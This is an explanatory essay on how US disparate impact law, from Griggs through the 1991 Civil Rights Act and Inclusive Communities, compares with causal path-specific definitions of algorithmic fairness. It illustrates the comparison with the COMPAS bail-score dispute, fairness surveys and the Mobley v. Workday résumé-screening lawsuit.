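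The agencies and the courts also differ over disparities that a later step offsets. If the firm's diploma rule excludes many people in group B, but a later interview favours that group enough to equalise the final hiring rates, the agencies will usually take no action. The Supreme Court does not accept equal final rates as a defence, so an applicant whom the diploma rule excluded can still challenge it.

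### How the burden moved

Suppose the firm has tried out 50 people with diplomas and 50 without. Of those with diplomas, 35 did well, compared with 31 of those without. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The law on whether the firm may keep its diploma rule on this evidence has changed over the years.

*Griggs* left open how an employer proves that a requirement is related to a job, a question the Court took up in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The company used two tests of general ability and had commissioned a validation study to check whether scores were related to performance. According to the teaching notes *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, the study covered ten groups of jobs, mostly near the top of the company's lines of promotion, and grouped them by their closeness in those lines without analysing the skills that each job needed.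 The Court found the study materially defective, in part because its results formed an "odd patchwork". The Court required tests to be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior" in the jobs that applicants were seeking.

The 1978 guidelines list three ways to validate a selection procedure. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict performance, a content study shows that the test samples the work itself, and a construct study shows that the test measures a trait important for the job. A diploma is not a sample of the work, so a firm that requires one would usually need a criterion-related or construct study. Judging by its 100 trial workers, the firm would probably fail to validate the requirement.

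Even a successful validation study establishes only an association. If supervisors rate people with diplomas more generously, the diploma will predict ratings whether or not those people work better. The pathway from race to the job then runs partly through the supervisors' opinion of diplomas, yet in an ordinary validation study the association would still support the diploma requirement.

By the late 1980s the justices disagreed about who had to prove business necessity. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), three of them wrote that the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the plaintiff has shown a disparity. Justice O'Connor wrote that it stays with the plaintiff throughout, and a majority adopted that view in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989).

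That case came from salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, white workers held most of the better-paid jobs, and the two groups slept and ate separately. The plaintiffs compared the racial make-up of the two kinds of job. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this comparison did not establish a disparate impact, because the plaintiffs should have compared the people in the better-paid jobs with the qualified people available for them. The companies hired many line workers through a mostly nonwhite union. If they had stopped doing so, the racial gap between the two kinds of job might have disappeared even if hiring for the better-paid jobs had not changed.

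This is a fair causal objection, but Justice Stevens answered it in his dissent. The line workers had shown they would take seasonal work in remote parts of Alaska, which few people in the general population would do, so the comparison was still informative. News of vacancies also travelled by word of mouth, and workers who slept and ate apart from the white staff were less likely to hear it.

The majority then changed what each side had to prove. Plaintiffs had to connect each practice they challenged to a disparity. Employers needed only to produce evidence that a practice significantly served their legitimate goals, and plaintiffs had to persuade the court that it did not. Any alternative plaintiffs proposed had to be equally effective, and the court could consider its cost.

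This reverses the result for the firm with 100 trial workers. It can offer the 35 successes against 31 as evidence that diplomas help, and an applicant from group B must then prove that diplomas don't help. The sample is too small to settle the question either way, so the firm wins.

The majority feared that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid the expense of defending every imbalance in court. It also noted that plaintiffs can obtain an employer's records during a lawsuit. Stevens replied that a justification is a defence, and that in ordinary civil cases a defendant who admits the harm has to prove the excuse. His argument seems stronger for requirements like Duke Power's, since the employer chose them and is best placed to test them before using them.

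Congress sided with Stevens in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which amended Title VII and returned the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the employer. The Act kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, with the exception for inseparable processes. It restored the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The firm with 100 trial workers would now lose again, even though its causal diagram, hiring rates and performance data have not changed since 1975.

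*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also limits what an employer may do when it doubts its own requirement. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and the results would have led to promotions only for white and Hispanic firefighters. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and the Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

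Suppose the hiring firm collects applications, sees that the diploma rule favours group A and cancels the hiring round for that reason. The firm was trying to close an indirect pathway, but it has let the applicants' group influence its decision directly. The gap in hiring rates would not justify this on its own. The firm would also need strong evidence that the rule was unrelated to the job or that it had refused a suitable alternative, as a plaintiff challenging the rule would argue. Dropping the rule before anyone applies is safer, because no identifiable applicant then loses a place.

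Xiang disputes the view that *Ricci* forbids engineers from correcting a program after they discover a disparity. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the examination, whereas people rarely study for an algorithm, and firms often revise their programs anyway. The Court also did not object to the city's earlier efforts to design a fair examination. But Xiang accepts that the ruling leaves the legality of such corrections very unclear.

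The Supreme Court made the most recent of these changes in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). It allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, but required plaintiffs to show "robust causality", meaning that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. If federal law had left the Texas housing department little choice, for example, its own policy might not be the cause, and if so the court should dismiss the case. The justices again wanted to avoid pressure for quotas.

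A diploma rule can meet this requirement easily. Suppose that, without the rule, the firm would hire the same number of people as before but take 46% of each group. The 12-point gap would disappear, so the rule causes the gap. The plaintiff does not need to show why fewer people in group B have diplomas.

### How the doctrine differs from path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness and the disparate impact doctrine can both forbid the diploma rule, but courts apply the doctrine to a practice rather than a causal pathway. A firm that loses in court must stop using the rule for everyone. Under a path-specific definition, a firm could keep using diplomas but remove the influence of group membership on them, for example by crediting some people in group B with the diploma they would have had in group A.

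American law leaves little room for that correction. Title VII forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, by race or sex. Adjusting credit for diplomas on either basis would very likely be disparate treatment. Nilforoshan and colleagues found that most undominated admissions policies use separate cut-offs for each group. The Title VII ban would also apply to an employer that used such cut-offs with a test.

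One practice can also contain several pathways. An employer might use applicants' addresses because people who live nearby arrive on time, but addresses also indicate race because of housing segregation. An analyst with suitable data could permit the pathway through travel time and forbid the rest. A court would more likely ask whether the employer may use addresses at all, and then whether using travel time alone would be a less discriminatory alternative.

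Under this doctrine, a plaintiff has to establish that the practice causes the gap, but does not need a complete causal diagram that also explains the links between race, family and schooling. The Court in *Griggs* did explain the role of segregated schools, but the test that Congress enacted in 1991 does not require such a history.

For this reason the doctrine also covers gaps that arise from common causes. Suppose the 12-point gap is entirely spurious, because a shared history has left group B with poorer families and therefore fewer diplomas. Most causal definitions of fairness would permit the gap, but the four-fifths ratio is still 0.77, and the firm must still justify its rule. Whether an address is a mediator or a common cause is disputed, and the answer changes the result of a path-specific analysis, but it makes no difference at the first step in court.

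Courts also have a rule for inconclusive evidence. Bhadane and colleagues could call the fairness of Berkeley's admissions undecidable, but a judge has to rule for one side, and the burden of persuasion determines which. The diploma example showed that shifting this burden can permit or forbid a pathway without any new fact about the job. A path-specific definition includes no such rule, so an analyst who cannot estimate an effect precisely must decide separately whether to treat the pathway as fair.

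A less discriminatory alternative can defeat even a justified practice. Suppose a larger study shows that 70% of people with diplomas do the job well, compared with 40% of those without, and that these rates are the same in both groups. Under the diploma rule, 65 of every 100 people hired would do well, compared with about 60 if the firm hired at random, so the firm can argue that the diploma is job related. But if an applicant shows that a short trial of the work would also produce 65 good workers in every 100, with hiring rates of 48% and 44% for the two groups, the firm must adopt the trial or lose the case. By contrast, under a path-specific definition, a permitted pathway stays permitted even if someone invents a better test.

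Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, bring a similar concern into causal analysis. They measure how much a program's prediction error rises when its designers close a pathway, and compare that increase with the reduction in the gap between groups. They do this separately for the direct and indirect pathways, and find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in conflict.

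A court could use such figures at the second step. In the example, hiring at random instead of by diploma removes a 12-point gap but yields about 6 fewer good workers per 100 hires. This measures the employer's interest, but it does not establish whether a difference of 6 workers is enough to make the diploma necessary. The figure also depends on how the employer recorded good work, so biased performance ratings would make the pathway look more valuable than it is.

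### Who must prove that an alternative exists

In the same article, Plečko and Bareinboim misstate the law. They write that, to argue business necessity, the plaintiff must show that no other practice "is less discriminatory and achieves the same utility", which would require plaintiffs to disprove their own claims. Under Title VII, the employer argues business necessity, and the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory practice does exist.

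The employer has to show that its practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. It does not have to prove that no alternative exists, so changing "plaintiff" to "employer" would not correct the sentence. If nobody looks for an alternative, the employer wins at the third step. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the order correctly and explains why it matters for automated decisions.

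They imagine an applicant who challenges a program that screens written applications and video interviews. The applicant shows a disparity, and the employer shows that the program finds suitable candidates quickly. To win, the applicant must prove that a comparable program could do the same with a smaller disparity. Building one takes computing power and training data that few plaintiffs have. If the applicant asks for the employer's data or access to the program, the employer or its supplier may refuse, claiming that they are trade secrets, and the judge may agree.

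Xiang also points out that engineers have usually already adjusted the program to predict the employer's chosen measure of success as accurately as possible, so a change that reduces the gap will tend to reduce accuracy too. The plaintiff may need a better method or less biased data to match the original program's accuracy. Computer searches for less discriminatory alternatives have made this easier, but the plaintiff still has to prove the result.

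Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer that conducts a validation study should also investigate suitable alternatives, and should choose the one with less adverse impact if two procedures are about equally valid. Making employers do part of the search seems sensible for automated systems, because the employer or its supplier can compare several versions of a program before using any of them. But the guidelines do not change the burden of persuasion in court, and an employer has less reason to search if the results could help a future plaintiff.

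### Xiang's case for causal methods

To correct a program's bias, engineers usually need to know which group each person belongs to. But American courts are suspicious of decisions that take race or sex into account. Xiang warns that the law could permit biased programs while forbidding attempts to repair them. A rule proposed by the federal housing department in 2019 would have moved the law closer to that outcome. It would have protected a program from disparate impact claims if the program was predictive and did not rely on protected attributes or close substitutes for them. The final rule, issued in 2020, left this protection out.

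Xiang proposes that courts ask what effect race has on a decision and give less weight to whether race appears among a program's variables. Engineers would estimate how an applicant would have fared if the employer had perceived their race differently. They could then use race in the program to remove its causal influence on the decision. Xiang argues that the law already provides a basis for this, because discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute and *Inclusive Communities* requires a causal connection.

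The argument is strongest for disparate treatment, where courts already ask whether an employer would have treated someone differently if that person's race or sex had been different. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2020 when it held that discrimination against gay employees is sex discrimination. It imagined changing an employee's sex but not the sex of the people the employee was attracted to. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* warns that this idea of causation is narrow and could produce less favourable results for civil rights in other cases.

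Xiang combines two causal questions about disparate impact. *Inclusive Communities* requires a link from the defendant's policy to the gap between groups, while causal definitions of fairness measure the influence of the protected attribute on the decision. A plaintiff can prove that a diploma rule causes a gap without proving that race caused anyone to lack a diploma. If courts also required the second link, plaintiffs could no longer challenge gaps that arise from common causes.

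The proposed remedy is also legally uncertain. Title VII bans adjusting test results by race, with no exception for adjustments that remove the effects of race, and a court might treat a hiring program's score as a test result. Xiang acknowledges that the majority in *Inclusive Communities* preferred remedies that do not use race.

Causal methods could still improve the evidence. Xiang describes a program that predicts performance reviews and prefers applicants with computer science degrees, most of whom are men, to applicants with economics degrees. An analyst could estimate how much of the gap between men and women comes through the degree and how much from other information in the application. The employer would still have to show that the job requires computer science, and the court would have to decide whether past performance reviews are good enough evidence of that.

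## COMPAS risk scores: criminal history, court decisions and public opinion

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a computer's estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is one of the most widely used. Its maker, equivant (formerly Northpointe), scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

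In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. It had obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and studied the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Reporters matched the scores to court and jail records and counted who had a new arrest within two years, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The table covers the Black and white defendants with two years of records, and groups medium and high scores as "higher risk".

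| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been mislabeled as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica did not contest the company's figure, and itself put the rate of new arrests among higher-risk defendants at about 60% for both groups. The two sides disagreed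 about which rates should be equal across groups, not about the data.

### The pathway through prior arrests

Much of the argument concerns one causal pathway, in which race can affect how closely police watch a person, which affects the arrest record and therefore the score. In ProPublica's statistical model, each prior offence raised the odds of a higher-risk label by about 31%, with age, sex, race, the current charge and later arrests held constant. A judge may see the record as the best available evidence of what a defendant will do, while critics may object that it partly reflects where police focused their attention.

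An invented example shows how this pathway alone can produce the whole dispute. Suppose that 30% of defendants in group A and 50% in group B have a prior arrest. Over the next two years, police arrest 60% of those with a prior arrest and 20% of those without one, regardless of group. Police therefore arrest 32% of group A (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%) and 40% of group B (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%).

A program that uses these rates gives a score of 60% to people with a prior arrest and 20% to everyone else, and labels anyone above 50% higher risk. In both groups, 60% of the people with that label are arrested again. But the program also labels 18% of the people in group A who are not arrested again higher risk, compared with 33% in group B. It rates 44% of the people in group A who are arrested again low risk, compared with 25% in group B. Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint are both true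 of this program, although it never uses group membership. Whether it is fair depends on whether a judge may use prior arrests despite how people came to have them.

### Equal averages or equally predictive scores

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, call the list of permitted pathways the "business necessity set". They borrow the phrase from employment law, though the employment statute does not govern bail. For a diagram with direct, indirect and spurious pathways, the set is a row of three ones and zeros, so that (0, 1, 0) permits only the indirect pathway. Each pathway then has to meet one of two conditions:

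Forbidden pathway: effect of race on the score = 0

Permitted pathway: effect of race on the score = effect of race on the real outcome

If the set is empty, all three effects on the score must be zero. These effects add up to the gap between the groups' average scores, so the averages must be equal. Equal predictions across groups are known as statistical parity. In the example, if the groups are the same size, the program could achieve this by giving everyone a score of 36%. But police would later arrest 32% of the people with that score in group A and 40% in group B.

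If every pathway is allowed, the program can use everything on record, and its best score is each person's actual chance of a new arrest given that information. A score of 60% then means a 60% chance in either group. This is called predictive parity: people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests in both groups. Northpointe claimed something close to this for COMPAS.

If each score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and both groups receive each score equally often, their overall rearrest rates must be equal. When those rates differ, a score cannot have both properties. Researchers often present this as a forced choice between two ideas of fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the two ideas are the ends of a range, and that each possible set of permitted causal pathways has a position on it.

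They tested this on the Broward data by training four versions of a risk score. All four removed the direct effect of race. One also removed the indirect and spurious effects, one kept both, and the other two each kept one. The version that kept neither had the smallest gap in predictions between groups and the largest departure from predictive parity, while the version that kept both had the largest gap and the smallest departure. Accuracy rose as predictive parity improved. Permitting the spurious pathway, which in these data runs through age and sex, changed little, so most of the difference between versions came from whether they permitted criminal history.

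Matching the average effects does not guarantee predictive parity, because a designer could add random noise to a good score without changing any average. Plečko and Bareinboim's proof applies to a score that equals the true chance of the outcome given the recorded information.

ProPublica's measure, the error rate among people with no new arrest, also matches neither end of the range. Closing the pathway in the example equalises the error rates because everyone gets the same score, but in general a score with the same average for each group can still make more mistakes about one of them. The choice of which pathways to allow therefore explains much of the two sides' disagreement, although ProPublica's test remains different from statistical parity.

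Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, deal with those error rates directly. They consider scores whose predictions are right on average for the population as a whole at each level. For such scores, a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance in errors between groups must equal a fixed "total unfairness budget":

Budget = mean squared error × difference in a group's share between the two outcomes

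In the Broward table, Black defendants are 66% of the people with a new arrest and 55% of the people without one, so the second factor is about 0.12. Designers can move unfairness from one measure to the other, but they can shrink the total only by making better predictions. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements. In the four-version experiment, accuracy fell as the groups' predictions came closer together, but this does not contradict their conclusion because their budget does not include equal average predictions as a measure of fairness.

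### How much influence may a permitted pathway carry?

Most path-specific definitions of fairness restrict only the forbidden pathways. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, object that a permitted pathway can be used to discriminate if its influence has no limit. They give the historical example of redlining, in which American banks denied loans to people in certain areas and so to certain racial groups.

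Suppose the program in the bail example is permitted to use prior arrests, and its designer raises the score of people with a prior arrest from 60% to 80% and lowers everyone else's from 20% to 10%. The average score is now 31% in group A and 45% in group B. The gap in scores has grown to 14 points, while the gap in new arrests is still 8 points. The scores still satisfy a definition that checks only the forbidden pathways, because no influence travels along them.

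It can also happen unintentionally, as when the hiring program penalised easterners after the engineers deleted the group column. In a lending example from Grabowicz and colleagues, clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip code, but a program trained on their decisions with race removed from the data gives zip code some weight. If a regulator had put zip code on a list of permitted variables, the lender could cite the list.

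Their own remedy is to train the program with race included, so that it attributes the clerks' bias to race and gives zip code its true weight of zero. The program then makes a prediction for each applicant under every race and averages these predictions, weighted by each race's share of the population. In tests on three data sets, including COMPAS, this removed the influence of the protected attribute and kept the influence of the variables most correlated with it close to its original level. Most competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they did so by using the protected attribute or by changing the influence of the correlated variables, and they tended to be less accurate.

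Plečko and Bareinboim set a different condition for permitted pathways, which is that the effect of race on the score must equal its effect on the real outcome along the same pathway. In the bail example, this allows prior arrests to account for an 8-point gap in scores but not a 14-point gap. If a lender were permitted to use zip code, the gap in scores it produced between racial groups could not exceed the gap in repayment along that pathway.

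The limit is only as reliable as the record of the outcome. ProPublica counted new arrests because there is no record of all new crimes. Suppose that 40% of each group commits another offence, and that police arrest half of the offenders in group B and a quarter of those in group A. The records will show new arrests for 20% of group B and 10% of group A. If the pathway through policing is in the set, a score that exactly reproduces this 10-point gap meets the condition, even though the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Similarly, in the loan example, an analyst who used the clerks' past interest rates as the "real outcome" would be instructing the program to copy the clerks' bias.

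The condition also applies only to the total for each pathway. In the simple diagram, juvenile offences, adult offences and the current charge all belong to one indirect pathway, so a program could give one of them too much weight and another too little and still match the outcome overall. Plečko and Bareinboim note that an analyst can test finer pathways one at a time, but the number of pathways rises quickly in larger diagrams.

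### Weak and strong business necessity

A judge either detains a defendant or does not, so someone has to convert the score into a yes or a no. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that this step can turn a small difference into a large one. In its example, a firm's managers used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. The firm then installs a program whose only input is each applicant's sex. The program's most accurate scores are 49% for every woman and 51% for every man. The firm hires anyone who scores at least 50%, so it hires all of the men and none of the women.

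Plečko and Bareinboim measure the contribution of the cut-off with what they call the margin complement. For a score S and a cut-off t, it is:

M = [1 if S ≥ t, otherwise 0] − S

This is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The cut-off accounts for the 98-point difference, and the managers' earlier decisions account for the other 2 points. The example is deliberately extreme, and an employer could not lawfully use an applicant's sex like this. But a cut-off has the same effect along pathways that a court might well permit.

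In the bail example, a cut-off of 50% means that the judge detains everyone with a prior arrest, which is 30% of group A and 50% of group B. The gap in new arrests was 8 points, and the gap in detention is 20. Permitting the pathway through prior arrests does not settle whether the additional 12 points are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish two kinds of permission:

| Status of the pathway | Effect of race on the score | Effect of race added by the cut-off |
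|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Must be zero | Must be zero |
| Weak business necessity | Must equal the effect on the real outcome | Must be zero |
| Strong business necessity | Must equal the effect on the real outcome | No restriction |

Weak necessity is hard to apply, although it is the more appealing rule in principle. To keep the detention gap at 8 points, the judge could use a lottery to detain 60% of people with a prior arrest and 20% of people without one, but this would jail some low-risk defendants and release some high-risk ones by chance. With a finer range of scores, the court could instead set a separate cut-off for each group, but then race would directly affect who goes to jail. A court might reasonably choose strong necessity instead, but it would then be accepting a detention gap more than twice as large as the gap in arrests. A ruling that merely approved the use of criminal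 history would not show that anyone had considered this.

### An audit with an imagined court

Plečko and Bareinboim apply their method to the Broward data in both articles. In their diagram, race influences juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, while age and sex are only associated with race. The estimates below, from *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, are in percentage points with 95% margins of error. A positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants.

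| Part of the gap | In reoffending | In Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through offences and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The article supposes that a Broward County court has permitted use of the spurious pathway and forbidden use of the direct and indirect ones. The predictions would then violate the ruling on both forbidden pathways, because neither the direct nor the indirect effect is zero. They would comply on the spurious pathway, because the spurious effect in the predictions does not differ detectably from the spurious effect in reoffending.

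*Mind the Gap* describes another hypothetical hearing, where the court permits the indirect pathway as well. Plečko and Bareinboim now find no problem with the indirect effect. They report that it is lower for the score than for the outcome, although their definition requires the two to be equal. The direct effect still fails their test, and a small minority of defendants accounts for most of it. The cut-off contributes markedly along every pathway. However, the hypothetical court never said whether it had granted weak or strong necessity, so the auditors in the story start preparing an argument for the next hearing.

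Neither hearing took place, and Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of set "arbitrary". An opinion article in the AI Incident Database says the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's study in a decision limiting the use of risk assessments, but such a limit is not a list of the pathways a bail score may use. The audit shows how a court's list would change the verdict on criminal history, but it has no list from an actual court.

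In both versions, race has a direct effect on the score but no direct effect on the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim take this as a clear violation of the disparate treatment doctrine, but their data don't support that strong a conclusion. "Direct" here covers every influence of race that doesn't pass through the variables in the diagram. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education level and whether the defendant has a job, and neither is in the diagram. If race affects schooling and employment, part of the 6 points could be an indirect effect through them. The finding is still a good reason to demand the formula, which the company treats as proprietary. But an auditor would need the education and employment data to know whether a court should be ruling on the use of race or the use of unemployment.

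### Which inputs the public considers fair

Plečko and Bareinboim write that societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine the business necessity set. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues had looked for such a consensus by surveying 576 Americans. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the population. Respondents read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help make bail decisions. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out neutral ratings.

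| Information about the defendant | Example given to respondents | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Type of charge | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | Parole violations | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | Trouble paying bills | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Ability to "sweet talk" people | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether a hungry person may steal | 40% | 51% |
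| Neighbourhood safety | Crime in the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Family's and friends' criminal history | Friends' arrests | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | High school grades | 21% | 71% |

Respondents agreed almost unanimously on the first two rows. A majority judged five of the ten unfair. The panel ranked the ten in a similar order, but its members agreed less with one another, so the near-unanimous figures may be somewhat high for the whole country.

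In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, equivant says that most of the questionnaire's 137 items are "needs factors" that do not enter the risk score. Half of the categories therefore need not make up half of the score, and some of the respondents' objections may concern questions that never affected anyone's bail. Objections to the use of education are harder to dismiss, given what the company told ProPublica about its formula.

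The survey also asked about eight properties of each input, such as whether it is relevant, reliable or private, whether the defendant can control it, whether it causes people to break bail, and whether membership of a protected group can cause it. A single statistical rule used these answers to predict whether a respondent would call an input fair, with about 88% accuracy. Respondents seemed to reason similarly but disagree about the facts, especially the causal ones. Agreement on whether group membership causes an input was below 0.2 for all ten inputs, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

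Grgić-Hlača and colleagues see some hope in this, because people who share the same reasoning might reach the same judgment if better data settled the facts. Their results give less reason for hope about the policing pathway. Relevance had by far the strongest link to fairness, and each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by about 2.5. Whether people thought group membership caused an input made no detectable difference. So even if everyone were convinced that heavier policing lengthens Black defendants' records, most people might still approve of using criminal history.

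Later surveys had similar results. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) asked 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers similar questions about bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. In all six areas, people's views on whether an input made the decision more accurate generally predicted their fairness ratings better than any combination of seven other properties. Someone who approves of any input that improves accuracy will tend to put many inputs in the business necessity set.

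But people who compare outcomes may want the opposite. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which demographic parity, also called statistical parity, was the definition closest to people's idea of fairness in predicting crime. Demographic parity is the result when no pathways are allowed. Both findings can be sound, because respondents answered different questions, but no score can satisfy both preferences while police rearrest the groups at different rates. A legislature that polled the public would get a different list of allowed pathways depending on whether it asked about inputs or outcomes.

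### What a majority can settle

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight items in ProPublica's data, this time including age, sex and race. On average, respondents thought it largely fair to use the current charge and the adult record, less fair to use the juvenile record, and unfair to use age, sex or race. The first imagined court ruled nearly the reverse, allowing age and sex and excluding criminal history. The disagreement over age would matter in practice, because ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher-risk label among the factors it tested.

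Conservative respondents gave higher fairness ratings than liberal ones, with the most conservative and most liberal about one point apart on the seven-point scale, but people of all political leanings ranked the eight items in nearly the same order. Given this agreement, a legislature would have broad support for letting a bail score use the current charge and for excluding race, but it could expect disagreement over juvenile records. A company that planned to score defendants on their social lives would face objections from most people.

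The 94% approval of criminal history is much weaker evidence about whether the pathway from race through policing is acceptable. Respondents rated a kind of information, and their example was parole violations, which reflect street patrols less than arrest counts do. Nobody asked them whether a score should be allowed to pass on the effect of unequal policing, how large an effect would be acceptable, or whether a cut-off should be allowed to enlarge it. They could consistently approve of using criminal records and object to passing on or enlarging that effect.

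Discrimination law protects people whom a majority may be content to disadvantage, so a majority vote is a poor way to decide how the law should allow scores to affect them. Only about 19 of the 329 respondents in the later survey were Black, too few to show what Black Americans think. The surveys do not show a simple conflict between white people and everyone else, since white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies slightly less fair than other respondents did, though the difference was only weakly significant.

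Ratings differed more clearly by experience of the courts. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who had not. They made up about 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had sought out respondents with experience of the justice system, so they would be easy to outvote. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend including such people on the bodies that oversee these programs. The survey cannot show whether attending a hearing changed anyone's mind, since people who attend one may differ in other ways.

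Opinions also depend on how much people have heard about the issue. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) reports a survey of computer science students, who answered the same questions before and after an hour's lecture with discussion. As the title indicates, the discussion influenced their views. A poll meant to fill the business necessity set would likewise need to explain how police patrols affect arrest records and show how many more people from each group each rule would detain, before asking respondents whether a judge may count prior arrests.

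## Résumé screening: Mobley v. Workday and the PopResume tests

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California may have to decide which causal pathways a hiring program can use. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time.

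The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes Mobley's claims. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He argues that screening tools can infer race and age from such details, and from zip codes and membership of certain groups. He also claims that Workday's tools were trained on biased data, and that the personality tests some employers required disadvantaged people with depression or anxiety. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

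Workday told the trade publication HR Dive (2026) that its tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would not rule out the pathways Mobley describes, because a college or graduation year can act as a proxy.

### Can a software vendor be liable?

The federal laws on job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint, in which he called Workday an employment agency, in January 2024. In his amended complaint, he added the argument that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

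In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found the agent argument plausible. The laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. If an employer delegates a traditional task such as rejecting applicants, the company that takes it on can be liable as an employer, whether it uses people or software.

Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The employer chose the pathway from age to rejection in that example. With a screening tool, the vendor may have chosen the pathway, or the model may have learned it in training, and the employer may not know it exists.

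At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it without telling customers. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool did. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the law covered agents.

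The judge let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She found it plausible that the tools could detect his race and age from his résumé, but he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended them to discriminate. Knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect does not amount to intent. This weakens the match between direct effects and disparate treatment, because a plaintiff could lose a disparate treatment claim against the vendor even if its model lowered people's scores based on a race it had inferred.

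### One age claim against many employers' use of the tools

In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification of the age claim, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) limits this group to people who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020, onward and whose applications Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

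One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

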